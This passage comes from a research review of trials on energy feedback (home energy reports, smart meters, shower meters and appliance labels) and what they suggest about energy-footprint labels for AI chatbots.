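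These records cover the biggest purchases but miss anything people bought without claiming a rebate, such as light bulbs or a window air conditioner. The rest of the lasting effect must come from such small purchases or from habits, and the data cannot show how much comes from each. Savings were largest in winter at all three sites and also rose in summer at two, which suggests people changed how they heated and cooled their homes.

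The distinction matters for chatbots because their users have little equipment to replace. The nearest equivalent would be to make a model that uses less energy the default, a single decision that saves energy on every query. Writing shorter requests or asking for shorter answers takes effort each time, so people are more likely to stop doing it.

### Why later trials found smaller savings

The 2% average came from the first utilities to try the letters. By February 2013, utilities had begun 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used the first ten trials to predict the results of the other 101. Households in the first ten had saved 1.7% in their first year, slightly less than the earlier 2.0% average. After adjusting for differences between the households, Allcott predicted average savings of 1.7% to 1.9% at the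 later sites. The actual average was 1.26%, and the 46 sites that started after January 2012 averaged only 1.05%.

This is site selection bias, which arises when the places that adopt or test a programme first differ from other places in ways that change its effect. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas signed up sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also started with their heaviest users and later extended the programme to people with less to save. For-profit utilities tended to join later and got smaller effects, perhaps because their customers were less engaged. The characteristics of the utilities explained just under a third of the decline in savings over time, so a researcher who accounted for all of them would still have overestimated later savings.

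For a nationwide programme, the error would have overstated first-year savings by $560 million to $920 million. Each trial accurately measured the effect on its own households, so the error was not a failure of the trials themselves.

In the pilot study that inspired the letters, Schultz and colleagues (2007) hung energy comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb. According to Allcott, the effects were three to six times larger than even those in Opower's first ten programmes.

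Savings were smaller still outside the United States. *Social Norms and Energy Conservation Beyond the US* (Andor, Gerster and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial with 11,630 households in and around Kassel, Germany. Half received four quarterly letters modelled on Opower's, and these households cut their electricity use by about 0.7% (uncertainty range 0.2% to 1.2%).

The German letters differed from the American ones in ways that could have made their effect smaller or larger. The utility read its meters only once a year, so the first three letters repeated the same comparison. But the letters also set each household a goal of using 10% less and offered discounts on efficient appliances. The researchers attribute the smaller effect partly to the households' already low electricity use, about 2,300 kWh a year compared with some 12,000 kWh in an average American home. Air conditioning alone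 accounts for more than 2,000 kWh of the American figure but is rare in German homes.

Because German households started from lower consumption, they saved a smaller percentage of a smaller total. They saved about 16 kWh a year, while American households that received quarterly letters saved 191 kWh, almost twelve times as much. At a dollar per letter, the German programme cost $505 for every tonne of carbon dioxide it avoided. Andor and colleagues considered $38 a tonne worthwhile, based on an official US estimate of the damage a tonne causes. If the German savings lasted as long as the American ones, they would be 3.85 times as large in total, but avoiding a tonne would still cost about $131.

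Sending the comparison electronically would avoid printing and postage costs, and a footprint label in a chatbot would be similarly cheap. But Andor and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Byrne and colleagues in which electronic reports produced no significant average savings. A printed letter may get more attention than an email. Real-time displays are a different kind of electronic feedback to test, because they show energy use as it happens.

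### Advice, appeals and comparisons

All recipients in Opower's trials got both the tips and the comparison, so the results don't show which part of the letter worked, although many news reports credited the comparison. A trial of household water use in Georgia comes closer to separating the two effects. *Using Non-Pecuniary Strategies to Influence Behavior* (Ferraro and Price, 2013) reports the trial, which covered more than 100,000 households served by an Atlanta-area water utility during a drought in 2007.

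The utility divided households at random into four groups:

- no message
- advice on how to save water
- the same advice with an appeal to save water for the common good
- the advice and the appeal, with a comparison of the household's use the previous summer and that of the median household

Advice alone produced no significant reduction. Households that received the advice, the appeal and the comparison used about 4.8% less water than those that received no message. The comparison had more influence than the advice or the appeal, but it accounts for only part of the 4.8%. The drought may also have made people more willing to respond than they would be in a normal year.

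Heavy users responded most to the comparison. Ferraro and Price also identified these households as the least sensitive to price, so comparisons may influence people whom higher bills don't. The comparison's effect weakened over time.

The result for advice is the most discouraging part of this trial for a footprint label. A bare per-query figure includes no appeal or comparison, and it doesn't even tell users how to save. *The Impact of Behavioral Science Experiments on Energy Policy* (2016), a review of energy experiments, similarly concluded that information can help reduce energy use but does not always work.

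### When light users learn that they are below average

Unlike advice, comparisons can make careful households less careful, because they learn that their neighbours use more. In the California pilot, Schultz and colleagues found that households with low consumption used more energy after seeing the neighbourhood average. Psychologists call this the boomerang effect. The increase disappeared when the researchers added a sign of approval for using less, and Opower put smiley faces in its letters to prevent the same effect.

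In Opower's own trials, even the lightest-using tenth of households reduced their consumption slightly on average. Allcott also compared households just on either side of the cut-offs between the letter's verdicts, which used almost the same amount of electricity but received different messages. The verdicts, with their smiley faces, made no significant difference to whether relatively light users increased their use.

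The tips or the reminder may have offset any boomerang effect, or the effect may have been weaker outside one suburb. An average reduction of 0.3% could also include increases in some homes and decreases in others. Comparing AI users with their peers would carry the same risk. A few very heavy users could pull the average above what most people use, so the median, which the Georgia utility used, would be a safer benchmark.

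### What the letters cost the people who receive them

Counting only kilowatt-hours makes every saving look like a gain, even if someone sat in a cold room to achieve it. People who receive the reports may also spend time or money on saving energy, or feel guilty. Allcott and Kessler (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, tried to include these drawbacks by asking recipients to choose between the reports and money.

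The experiment involved 19,929 natural gas customers in New York State, half of whom received up to four letters in the winter of 2014–15. The last letter contained a survey with real consequences. One question offered a choice between a $10 cheque and a $9 cheque with four more letters. Someone who chose the second option valued another year of letters at $1 or more. Other questions used different amounts, so the survey could also measure how much money a person would give up to avoid the letters.

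According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, recipients valued another year of home energy reports at about $2.80 on average. One in five would have paid at least $9, but 34% preferred not to receive the reports even for free.

The comparison with neighbours, which had done most to reduce water use in Georgia, seems to have made the letters less welcome in New York. Some versions of the survey reminded people of the comparison, and this reduced the average value they placed on the letters by $0.69. A reminder about the environment had no such effect. Heavy users were more likely to report that the letters made them feel guilty or pressured, and less likely to report feeling inspired or proud.

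The New York programme raised welfare, which researchers define as everyone's benefits minus everyone's costs, by $0.77 per household. The energy savings cost recipients about $2.10 in time, money, discomfort and guilt. An evaluation that ignored these costs would have reported a gain of about $2.87, almost four times the actual figure. Across all the home energy reports that utilities had introduced by January 2017, the same omission could overstate the gains by $620 million.

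People differed widely in how they valued the letters. Allcott and Kessler developed a way to predict which households would benefit most and calculated that sending letters only to them would double the welfare gain. Selecting the heaviest users would be simpler and save more energy per letter, but more letters would go to the people most likely to feel guilty about them.

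## Smart meters, home displays and shower meters

A home energy report arrives weeks after a household has used the electricity it describes. A digital meter with a screen can cut that delay to seconds, which is much closer to the timing of a per-query figure. Screens that show the whole home's consumption have saved about as much as the reports did, around 2% or 3%. A small meter that shows only the shower's consumption cut the energy used there by 22% in volunteers' homes and by 11% in hotels.

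### Britain's home displays

Between 2007 and 2010, four British energy suppliers tested displays, advice and more detailed bills on 61,344 households in the Energy Demand Research Project. The suppliers and the government funded the project jointly. Of these households, 18,370 had smart meters, which record consumption automatically and can feed a display in the home. Raw and Ross (2011) analysed the results for the energy regulator, Ofgem, in *Energy Demand Research Project*.

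Households with both a smart meter and a real-time display generally used about 3% less energy. Most of the electricity saving came from the display, which typically added 2 to 4 percentage points to what the smart meter saved alone. The effect lasted until the trials ended. For gas, households saved about 3% from the smart meter itself or from some part of having it installed. A live reading is probably less useful for gas because people adjust their heating only occasionally.

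Almost nothing worked without a smart meter. Clip-on displays, which do not need one, saved about 1% of electricity in one supplier's trial and had no detectable effect in the others. Presentation also mattered. Scottish Power, the only supplier to find no benefit from displays with smart meters, had told customers that the meter replacement was routine. EDF customers with smart meters who were sent short tips over many months, along with clear comparisons with their past use, saved 2.3% of their electricity in the first year and 4.0% in the second. Another supplier's comprehensive booklet, sent once, had no measurable effect. The suppliers' websites also had no measurable effect, probably because few customers visited them.

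In surveys, British households also valued seeing the cost of their energy more than the number of kilowatts, and few noticed the carbon dioxide figures or found them useful. Many liked a traffic-light signal for high consumption. People only complained about an audible alarm, and it saved no extra energy. A chatbot label in grams of carbon dioxide would therefore show the kind of figure that these households mostly ignored.

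Britain went on to install smart meters nationwide, and had about 41 million by the end of 2025, according to the UK government's *Smart metering roll-out* (2026). Officials had forecast in 2019 that the meters would cut electricity use by 3.0% and gas use by 2.2%. Three estimates of the actual first-year savings are available:

| Meters installed | Evidence | Electricity | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
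| 2011 | early official analysis | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 2015–2018 | seven studies from four suppliers | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| 2015–2018 | national consumption records (median) | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The supplier studies come from a 2023 meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies. Only four of the ten largest suppliers had evidence good enough to include. The last row has wider coverage. The UK government's *Monitoring smart meter energy savings using the National Energy Efficiency Data-Framework* (2024) grouped homes by supplier and year of installation, and compared each group with similar homes that still had traditional meters. If electricity use fell by 4% in homes with smart meters and by 1.5% in the others, for example, the estimated saving would be 2.5%. Estimated savings across all the groups ranged from 1.0% to 3.4% in the first year. In the third year they were between 2.4% and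 2.9%, so people did not simply lose interest.

These meters were not assigned at random, and although the government's analysts could match homes on recorded characteristics, they could not match them on how much the occupants wanted to save energy. The estimates also include the effects of everything else that came with a smart meter, including accurate bills, the installer's advice and a national publicity campaign, so the display's own effect could be well below 2.5%.

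### A price rise with and without a display

Jessoe and Rapson (2014), in *Knowledge Is (Less) Power*, randomly assigned 437 Connecticut households to three groups to separate the effect of a display from the effect of a price rise. A control group of 207 paid the normal price. Another 130 faced six temporary price rises in July and August 2011, each lasting two or four hours. The remaining 100 faced the same price rises and also received a display showing their electricity use, the current price and their estimated monthly bill.

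The researchers gave each household in the two price groups an account with $100 in it and deducted the extra cost of any electricity used during a price rise. Households kept what was left. The table shows how much less electricity they used than the control group while prices were high.

| Price rise per kWh | Warning | Price rise only | Price rise and display |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | one day | 7% | 17% |
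| $1.25 | 30 minutes | no reduction | 8% |

A price rise announced a day ahead was more effective than a larger one at short notice, presumably because people had time to plan. The 8% in the last row could be due to chance. But when Jessoe and Rapson combined all six events, the display group clearly responded more than the group with only the price rise.

The reason seems to be that knowing a price is not much use without knowing the quantity. The extra cost of leaving something on is:

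extra cost = price rise × power × time

When the price of electricity rises by $0.50 per kWh, running a three-kilowatt air conditioner for four hours costs $6 more, while running a ten-watt bulb for the same four hours costs two cents more. Someone who doesn't know this may turn off the lights and leave the air conditioning on. A display lets people switch on an appliance and watch the number change. The households received theirs two to four months before the first price rise, so they had time to experiment.

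The display seems to have done more than remind people that the price had gone up. Every household in both price groups was due a message by phone, text or email before each event, and the utility recorded who received it. Among households that did, those with a display still cut their use by more. Households that looked at the display most often in the first month also responded most strongly. That fits the learning explanation, although people keen to save money may look at displays more often anyway.

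Several features of the trial limit how far the result applies. The utility emailed 60,000 customers to recruit volunteers, and the participants were wealthier than average. In the display group, 28 of the 100 households dropped out, mostly because installation was troublesome to arrange, compared with six of the 130 that had only the price rise. The percentages in the table count dropouts in their original groups so that their loss doesn't exaggerate the display's effect.

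The trial's larger limitation as evidence about footprint labels is that no group received a display without a price rise. It shows that information can make people more responsive to price, but not that information alone would have had any effect. Over the two months, both price groups gradually used less electricity even on days with normal prices. Between 7 and 8 pm, the fall was 24% for households with only the price rises and 21% for those that also had a display. The display seems to have added little when there was no price rise to respond to, which is the usual situation for someone with a flat-rate chatbot subscription.

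### Smaller savings in better-controlled studies

Early results in this field had looked far better than those of the British officials and the Connecticut researchers. *Information strategies and energy conservation behavior* (Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio, 2013) combined 156 trials from 1975 to 2012, with more than half a million participants in 13 countries. The trials tested energy-saving tips, home visits, comparisons with neighbours, financial incentives and several kinds of feedback. The average reported reduction in electricity use was 7.4%.

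In the 22 trials that had a control group and also adjusted for weather and household characteristics, the average saving was 2.0%. In 75 trials without such controls, it was 9.6%. A weak design could inflate a result because, for example, if researchers install displays in January and read the meters again in April, a drop in energy use caused by warmer weather will look like an effect of the displays.

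Study quality may not account for the whole difference. When Delmas and colleagues analysed the trials' features together, they found that savings were about six percentage points smaller in trials that adjusted for household characteristics, while having a control group made almost no difference. The trials with those adjustments were also more likely to show households how their use compared with their neighbours'. The 2% therefore partly reflects the type of programme that researchers evaluated most carefully, and it matches the savings from Opower's early letters.

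The average saving was 11% in the 19 or so trials that used real-time feedback. After allowing for study design and the other measures people received, the extra saving with real-time feedback was 1.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The equivalent figure for in-person advice was larger, at 5.7 points. These figures come from comparing trials in different places and decades, so they are much weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly chosen groups in the same trial.

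McKerracher and Torriti's 2013 review of 33 trials of home displays found a similar pattern. Average savings were 2.6% in the best studies, which used representative samples, and 8.2% in studies with small groups of volunteers and a lot of contact with the researchers.

That contact can change behaviour even if the device does nothing, because people may use less energy when they know someone is observing them. Researchers call this the Hawthorne effect. In *Does Information Feedback from In-Home Devices Reduce Electricity Use?*, Attari, Gowrisankaran and colleagues (2014) offered households in New York apartments a device that shows the electricity used at individual sockets. Consumption fell by 12% to 23% among households that received the offer. It fell by a similar amount among those that declined the device, and the sockets with devices did not account for the drop. The device therefore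 probably did not cause the saving, but measuring only the overall reduction would have made it appear to.

### A meter in the shower

Whole-home displays combine the energy use of everything running in the home into one number. In *Overcoming Salience Bias*, Tiefenbeck, Goette and colleagues (2018) tested feedback on a single activity, showering, in 697 Swiss households. They chose showering because it uses a surprising amount of energy. The average shower in the study took about four minutes and used 45 litres of water and 2.6 kWh of energy, more than a modern refrigerator uses in four days.

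Participants fitted a small meter between the shower hose and the handheld showerhead. The flowing water powered it, so it came on whenever someone took a shower. The screen showed water use in litres, water temperature, energy use in kilowatt-hours, an efficiency grade from A to G and a polar bear on an ice floe that shrank as energy use increased. It did not compare users with other people.

The researchers randomly assigned the households to three groups. For the first ten showers, every meter showed only the temperature, which gave the researchers a baseline for each household. After that, the control group still saw only the temperature, a second group saw the full display, and a third saw the full display plus the amount of water used in the previous shower.

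From the eleventh shower, the two groups with feedback used 0.59 kWh and 9.5 litres less per shower than the control group, a reduction of 22% in both energy and water. The full effect appeared as soon as the display switched on and did not weaken over the two-month study. Longer studies of similar feedback, some lasting up to 16 months, also found stable savings among volunteers. By contrast, people acted on the first home energy reports for a week or two and then partly forgot them.

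People saved mainly by taking shorter showers, which fell in length by 51 seconds. Water flow and temperature hardly changed, and the number of showers stayed about the same. The equivalent for a chatbot would be asking for shorter answers without asking fewer questions.

The live numbers seem to have been enough on their own. Adding the previous shower's total made no difference, even in two-person homes, where the researchers had expected that seeing how much a partner had used might add some social pressure. In a separate test of the display's design, the polar bear, if it had any effect, made the feedback less useful.

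Those numbers did not have to be very accurate either. The meter calculated only the heat that went into the water:

energy = mass of water × 4.19 kJ per kg per °C × temperature rise

If cold water enters at 12°C, heating 45 litres to the study's average of 36°C takes about 1.26 kWh. The researchers' figure of 2.6 kWh also includes losses in the heating system. By this estimate, people responded even though the screen showed only about half the energy a shower used.

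### Who saved most

The fifth of households with the highest initial use saved 1.42 kWh per shower, while the fifth with the lowest saved 0.09 kWh. A long shower is easier to shorten than a short one. Some of this gap may be chance, because a household whose first ten showers happened to be unusually long would probably have taken shorter ones later anyway.

The fifth of participants who cared most about the environment saved 0.74 kWh, but even the fifth who cared least saved 0.48 kWh. People who like to track their progress towards goals also saved more than those who don't. Age, income and gender had no clear effect.

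The feedback also made people's estimates of their water use more accurate. At the start, someone whose showers used ten litres more than another person's guessed only about four litres more on average. After two months, the difference in guesses was about nine litres among people with the full display and three in the control group. The display therefore gave people new information and also drew their attention to the water, and the trial can't show how much of the saving came from each.

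All the participants had volunteered and had already taken part in a study of electricity displays. They were younger and better educated than the Swiss population, though slightly less concerned about the environment. They knew this study was about saving energy. Most also had a financial reason to save, since the researchers estimate that an average household would cut its bills by $87 a year.

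### Hotel guests who had not volunteered

A second trial, published in 2019, removed both the volunteering and the financial reward. Guests at six Swiss hotels didn't know they were part of an experiment and paid nothing extra for a long shower. Researchers installed the same meters in 265 rooms and recorded 19,596 showers between February and April 2016. They randomly assigned about 60% of the rooms to have the full display, and meters in the rest showed only the temperature.

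Guests with the full display used 0.215 kWh less per shower than the control group's average of 1.883 kWh, a saving of 11.4%. In the rooms where the meters recorded water flow, the saving was 10.0% after adjusting for it. At 40 Swiss francs, a meter would pay for itself in about 2.2 years, and the hotel rather than the guest would get the savings.

The effect in hotels was about half the size of the effect in homes, but volunteering and money don't necessarily explain the difference. Hotel showers used less energy to begin with, probably because more of them had water-saving showerheads. In the household trial, each extra kilowatt-hour of initial use went with about 0.32 kWh of extra savings. The hotel control group used 0.74 kWh less per shower than the household control group, which would reduce the expected saving by 0.24 kWh. The household volunteers saved 0.46 kWh during their first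 three showers with feedback. Subtracting 0.24 kWh leaves 0.22 kWh, almost exactly what the hotel guests saved.

The match is suggestive, but interpreting it this way depends on a relationship between households in one study also holding between homes and hotels. Guests may also have taken the display as a sign that the hotel was watching their water use. The control group's meters only partly solve this problem, because a temperature reading is less likely to make guests feel monitored than a running count of litres. Two of the researchers had co-founded the company that makes the meters, but they did not choose the hotels, assign the rooms or analyse the data.

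The hotel guests hadn't volunteered, but most stayed only one or a few nights, so the trial covered only their first few showers and couldn't measure whether savings lasted. The evidence for lasting savings therefore comes from people who volunteered.

### Why the shower meter beat the whole-home display

The Swiss households came from the group of customers who had taken part in the earlier study of electricity displays, so the comparison is unusually direct.

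| | Whole-home electricity display | Shower meter |
|---|---|---|
| Saving per household per day | 0.2 kWh | 1.2 kWh |
| Share of total household energy | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The shower meter saved about six times as much energy, although it affected only one activity. Its 22% saving on shower energy can't be compared directly with the 2% saving on electricity from home energy reports, because the percentages refer to different totals. Electricity is about a quarter of the energy that European homes use, so a 2% cut in electricity is about 0.5% of the total. As a share of the home's total energy, the shower meter's saving is about ten times that of a typical report.

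The earlier Swiss displays also showed consumption in real time, so speed alone can't explain the difference between the two devices. Tiefenbeck and colleagues argue that the shower meter worked because it connected the number to something the person was doing and could immediately change. The count starts at zero with each shower, includes only the water that person uses, and stops when they turn off the tap. A whole-home display might show the same person the combined use of a refrigerator, a computer and someone else's television, and they would have to work out which one to switch off.

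The shower meter was also hard to miss, because people didn't have to open a website, as the British suppliers' customers did, or walk to a screen in another room. That may be why even participants with little interest in the environment responded.

Much of the absolute saving came from targeting showers, because heating water takes far more energy than most things people do at home, and many people can shorten a shower without giving up much. The table's comparison also wasn't a randomised test of one device against the other. The households volunteered separately for the shower study, and the earlier display covered only electricity, so it missed the energy used for hot water in homes that heated it with other fuels.

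Like a shower meter, a figure under a chatbot's answer covers a single activity, but it appears only after the answer is finished. A counter that runs while an agent works through a long task would be closer to a shower meter, provided the user could stop the agent or switch it to a lighter model partway through.

The shower meter may have worked partly because it was new. Tiefenbeck and colleagues warn that people might pay less attention to each display, or find them all annoying, if real-time feedback spread to many parts of daily life. They recommend keeping such feedback for activities that use a lot of energy.

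## Energy labels on appliances, light bulbs and cars

An energy label on a refrigerator only has to influence people once, in the shop, whereas a shower meter has to influence them every day. A label shown to people choosing a chatbot's default model would be similar to the refrigerator label. Energy labels often change people's choices in surveys. But when researchers gave energy-cost information to people buying light bulbs in a shop, ordering a water heater by phone or looking for a car, it had no detectable effect on what they bought.

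### What the labels show

The European Union's label grades products from A (dark green) to G (red). It also lists electricity use in kilowatt-hours and details such as capacity and noise, but not the cost of the electricity. For refrigerators and many other appliances, the grade adjusts for size, so it reflects efficiency rather than total electricity use.

The American EnergyGuide, a yellow label required by law on most major appliances, gives more prominence to cost. It shows an estimated yearly running cost, the range of costs for similar models and the yearly energy use. Davis and Metcalf trace it to a 1975 law that required appliance labels from 1980 (*Does Better Information Lead to Better Choices?*, 2014). New cars in the United States have had fuel-economy labels since 1977. According to Brocklehurst, few other labels show running costs, partly because energy prices and usage vary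 so much.

Energy Star, a logo created by the US Environmental Protection Agency, is simpler still. Only highly efficient models may carry it, so a buyer learns that a product qualified but not by how much. The same appliance can have both the logo and an EnergyGuide label.

### Strong effects in surveys

Newell and Siikamäki (2013), in *Nudging Energy Efficiency Behavior*, asked 1,214 American homeowners to imagine having to replace their water heater. Each person made several choices between three heaters, none of which was both the cheapest to buy and the cheapest to run. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of 12 label designs, and about 100 people saw each design.

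Buyers pay for a heater up front and save on running costs later, so the researchers also measured each person's discount rate, the extra return they wanted for waiting a year for money. The median was 11%. At that rate, saving $100 a year over a heater's 13-year life is worth $675 today. At 5%, which is closer to the rates the US government uses to assess regulations, it is worth $939.

The table shows how much more people would pay for a heater that saved them $1 in running costs, valued in today's money. Someone trying to minimise total cost would pay $1 more.

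| Label | Using each person's own discount rate | Using a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost only | $0.80 | $0.56 |
| Full EnergyGuide | $1.04 | about $0.67 |
| EnergyGuide with Energy Star | $1.50 | $1.23 |

A European-style grade combined with a running cost had about as much influence as the EnergyGuide and Energy Star labels together. Resources magazine's *Can Product Labels Nudge Energy Efficient Behavior?* notes that grades and endorsements may push choices "beyond what makes economic sense". A buyer who pays $1.50 to save $1 loses 50 cents, although the lower energy use may still benefit everyone else.

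People who saw only kilowatt-hours valued electricity at 11.8 cents per kWh when their own discount rates were applied, close to the average retail price of 11.5 cents. They could apparently convert energy into money without help.

Carbon dioxide figures also made people value savings more, on average, but mattered less than running costs. Newell and Siikamäki estimate that the figures had the opposite effect on about 15% of people, possibly because environmental issues are politically divisive in the United States. On average, participants would pay $12 to $18 to avoid a ton of emissions. At $18, avoiding the emissions from a thousand median Gemini prompts would be worth about a sixth of a cent, even with the higher, location-based carbon factor.

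Davis and Metcalf tested whether more accurate labels lead to better choices. They asked 2,440 people to make three hypothetical choices between air conditioners. The control group saw running costs based on national averages, while the other group saw costs for their own state. The same medium-sized air conditioner costs $28 a year to run in Washington state and $316 in Florida.

With the state figures, people in states with high running costs chose more efficient models and people in states with low running costs chose less efficient ones, so average efficiency hardly changed. These choices reduced the lifetime cost of an air conditioner, including its purchase price, by about $10 on average and by $23 in the high-cost states. Both groups saw a label, so the experiment can't show the effect of having one.

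Most participants couldn't say afterwards whether their labels had used national or state prices. They had not adjusted the numbers for local conditions. If chatbot users also don't adjust the figures they see, someone who runs long agent tasks might judge their own footprint by a median figure for short questions.

### Little or no effect on real purchases

Research on light bulbs offers the most direct comparison between choices made in an online experiment and in a shop. Allcott and Taubinsky (*Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, 2015) studied the choice between traditional incandescent bulbs and compact fluorescents, the main energy-saving type before LEDs became common. In the online experiment, 1,533 Americans each had $10 to spend and chose between the bulbs at various prices. The researchers picked one of each person's choices at random, sent that person the bulbs they had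 chosen and let them keep the change, so people were spending real money.

Some participants learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a compact fluorescent, including the bulbs and electricity. They had to answer a quiz question about the difference. When the two packages cost the same, 77% of the informed group chose the compact fluorescent, 12 percentage points more than in the control group.

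In the other experiment, research assistants interviewed 1,087 shoppers in four branches of a home-improvement chain and gave a random half of them a personal estimate of running costs, which took about three minutes. The main analysis covered 793 shoppers, all of whom bought a type of bulb that a compact fluorescent could replace. The information increased compact fluorescents' share of purchases by only 0.4 percentage points. The uncertainty range runs from a fall of 5.0 points to a rise of 5.8, so a modest effect is possible, but one as large as the online result is unlikely. An extra 20% discount on compact fluorescents, worth about 63 cents a bulb, increased their share by around 10 points.

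Allcott and Sweeney (2014), in *The Role of Sales Agents in Information Disclosure*, studied a more expensive purchase, gas water heaters, at the call centre of a large American retailer. They randomly assigned 23,347 interested callers to different sales approaches. On some calls, the agent's screen showed a script explaining that an Energy Star heater cost about $220 more but would save a typical household $40 a year, or $480 over 12 years. Other callers were eligible for a $25 or $100 rebate, and on some calls the agent would earn a $25 bonus for selling an efficient heater.

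The information had no detectable effect on sales. One reason is that agents followed the instructions on only about a fifth of the more than 2,000 recorded calls the researchers checked. But even after adjusting for agents' failure to follow instructions, and counting only buyers who could have chosen an Energy Star model, the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 4.9 percentage points. The $100 rebate did increase sales of efficient heaters, and combining it with the agent's bonus seems to have increased them much more, although few callers were in that group.

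Agents mostly gave the information to callers who already seemed interested in saving energy. They had learned that other customers rarely wanted it, and discussing it took time away from the rest of the sale. A chatbot company could avoid this problem by showing everyone the same label, though it would still have to decide how prominent to make the label.

*Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (Allcott and Knittel, 2017) describes two experiments with car shoppers, one at seven Ford dealerships and the other online. Ford helped to fund the work but had no control over the analysis. Shoppers named the cars they were considering, and a random group then saw what each would cost to fuel, based on their own driving. The display converted these costs into familiar purchases, such as 182 gallons of milk or 8.7 tickets to Hawaii.

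Months later, the researchers asked participants what they had bought and got usable answers from 375 buyers in the dealership experiment and 1,489 in the online one. In both experiments, buyers who had received the information chose cars with about the same average fuel economy as buyers who had not. The results rule out, with 90% confidence, the possibility that the information led more than about 6% of buyers to switch from the less economical to the more economical of the two cars they had been considering. Only 22% of the dealership participants completed the follow-up survey, but the dropout rate was similar with and without the information.

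Immediately after seeing the information, online participants became slightly more likely to say they would choose the more economical of their two cars, a shift equivalent to moving from 25 to 25.2 miles per gallon. But they rated fuel economy as less important than the control group did. By the follow-up survey, four to 18 months later, there was no detectable difference in how much the two groups cared about fuel economy.

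### Why purchases changed less than survey answers

Water heaters show how large the gap between survey answers and purchases can be. In Newell and Siikamäki's survey, homeowners who saw only the Energy Star logo were willing to pay $667 more for a heater that carried it. Those heaters saved $109 a year on average. If the amount people would pay rises in proportion to the saving, they would pay about $245 more for a heater that saves $40 a year. The call centre charged about $220 more for one, so the average homeowner should have slightly preferred it to a standard model. Yet only 3.5% of customers who could have bought an Energy Star heater did.

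This comparison is rough, because the two studies involved different people and the survey included both electric and gas heaters. Still, it suggests that what people say they would pay in a survey is a poor predictor of sales. Newell and Siikamäki defend surveys by citing a review in which stated values averaged about 90% of those inferred from behaviour, but that review covered goods such as environmental quality rather than appliances.

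Participants in the online light-bulb experiment responded to the information even though they were spending real money, so the imaginary money in surveys is probably not the whole explanation. Like a survey, the experiment also removed most of the usual distractions. People chose between two packages on a screen, just after passing a quiz about the bulbs' running costs. In the shops, they faced hundreds of packages and often had other things to buy.

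Timing matters too. Car buyers received the information weeks or months before they bought a car and may have forgotten it. People whose water heater has just broken want a replacement quickly and may not care about savings over the next 12 years.

The field experiments also tested extra information rather than a first label. The shops already had displays comparing types of bulb, and the heaters and new cars already had official labels. If those had informed most of the people who were willing to consider energy use, the researchers' information would have had little further effect. Most chatbots have no label, so a first one could have a larger effect than these experiments suggest.

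The buyers were not well informed. Only 47% of the dealership shoppers and 33% of the online group could correctly identify which of their two preferred cars had better fuel economy. Among the water-heater buyers who answered a follow-up survey, 52% thought they had bought an Energy Star model, but only 2.1% had. Correcting people's beliefs won't necessarily make them choose efficient products, though. The average heater buyer thought an Energy Star model would cut energy costs by 32%, when the real saving was about 10%, so an accurate label would have made the efficient heater look less attractive.

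A chatbot's model menu resembles the online light-bulb experiment in some ways. It offers a few options, and a label could appear just as the user chooses between them. The lighter model also doesn't cost $220 more, so the main drawback is any loss of quality. But the bulb information described a $40 saving for the buyer, while a flat-rate subscriber saves no money by choosing a lighter model, so the 12-point increase can't be used as a forecast for chatbots.

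### How a good grade can hide high consumption

The EU calculates a refrigerator's grade from an index:

index = 100 × yearly electricity use ÷ standard use for its type and size

A lower index is better. Refrigerators with an index above 51 and up to 64 get a C, while those above 80 and up to 100 get an E. Here are two invented examples:

| | Large refrigerator | Small refrigerator |
|---|---|---|
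| Standard use for its type and size | 300 kWh | 130 kWh |
| Actual use | 180 kWh | 117 kWh |
| Index | 60 | 90 |
| Grade | C | E |

Someone who chooses the large refrigerator for its better grade will use 63 kWh more a year, an increase of 54%. At Altman's average for ChatGPT, that is enough electricity for about 185,000 queries. The grade helps people who need a large refrigerator choose an efficient one, but it misleads people who could manage with the small one unless they also read the kilowatt-hours on the label.

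An AI grade based on electricity per token, one of the options Boris Ruf proposed, would have the same weakness. Suppose one model uses 1 Wh per thousand tokens and answers a question in 2,000 tokens, while another uses 2 Wh per thousand but needs only 300. The first would get the better grade even though its answer uses 2 Wh and the other model's uses 0.6 Wh. A grade based on energy per completed task would rank the second model higher.

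Logos can also draw attention away from consumption. In Newell and Siikamäki's survey, adding the Energy Star logo made people more likely to choose the qualifying heater but less sensitive to differences in running costs. They cite a similar finding by Sébastien Houde that certification partly replaced people's own efforts to work out energy costs.

Even a plain number can mislead if the unit is badly chosen. American car labels used to show only miles per gallon, and many people assume that each extra mile per gallon saves the same amount of fuel. Davis and Metcalf point out that going from 10 to 15 miles per gallon saves about 33 gallons over 1,000 miles, while going from 30 to 35 saves only about five. The US added gallons per 100 miles to the label for 2013 models. A chatbot label would avoid this problem by using watt-hours per query rather than queries per kilowatt-hour.

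### From A+++ back to A

When the EU introduced its label in the 1990s, the best grade was A. As products improved, too many qualified for it, and the EU added A+, A++ and eventually A+++ instead of making the existing grades harder to earn. By the late 2010s, most new refrigerators and washing machines had at least one plus. A+ was by then the lowest grade that most new refrigerators could legally have, even though it sounded excellent.

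In March 2021, the EU returned to a scale from A to G for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, and in September it did the same for light bulbs. It set the new thresholds so high that almost no products earned an A at first, which left room on the scale for more efficient models. A refrigerator that had been A+++ could become a C or lower even though it used the same amount of electricity. The rules now require the European Commission to review a scale when it estimates that 30% of sales are in class A, or 50% in classes A and B combined.

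Rescaling is a bigger problem for AI because its efficiency can change much faster. A refrigerator has to use about 20% less electricity to move up one grade. If its energy use fell as fast as the median Gemini prompt's did in the year to May 2025, by an average of a quarter each month, it would go from just inside G to A in about four months. An AI grade would need to show its date, or services would soon cluster in the top class and old ratings would become meaningless.

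### Manufacturers and minimum standards

Labels can also save energy by changing what companies make. Newell and Siikamäki cite a 1999 study which found that energy-saving innovation in home appliances responded much more strongly to energy prices after the US required labels. This is probably because buyers could see which models would save them money when electricity became more expensive, so manufacturers had more to gain by improving them. None of the experiments on shoppers could detect this change in what manufacturers make.

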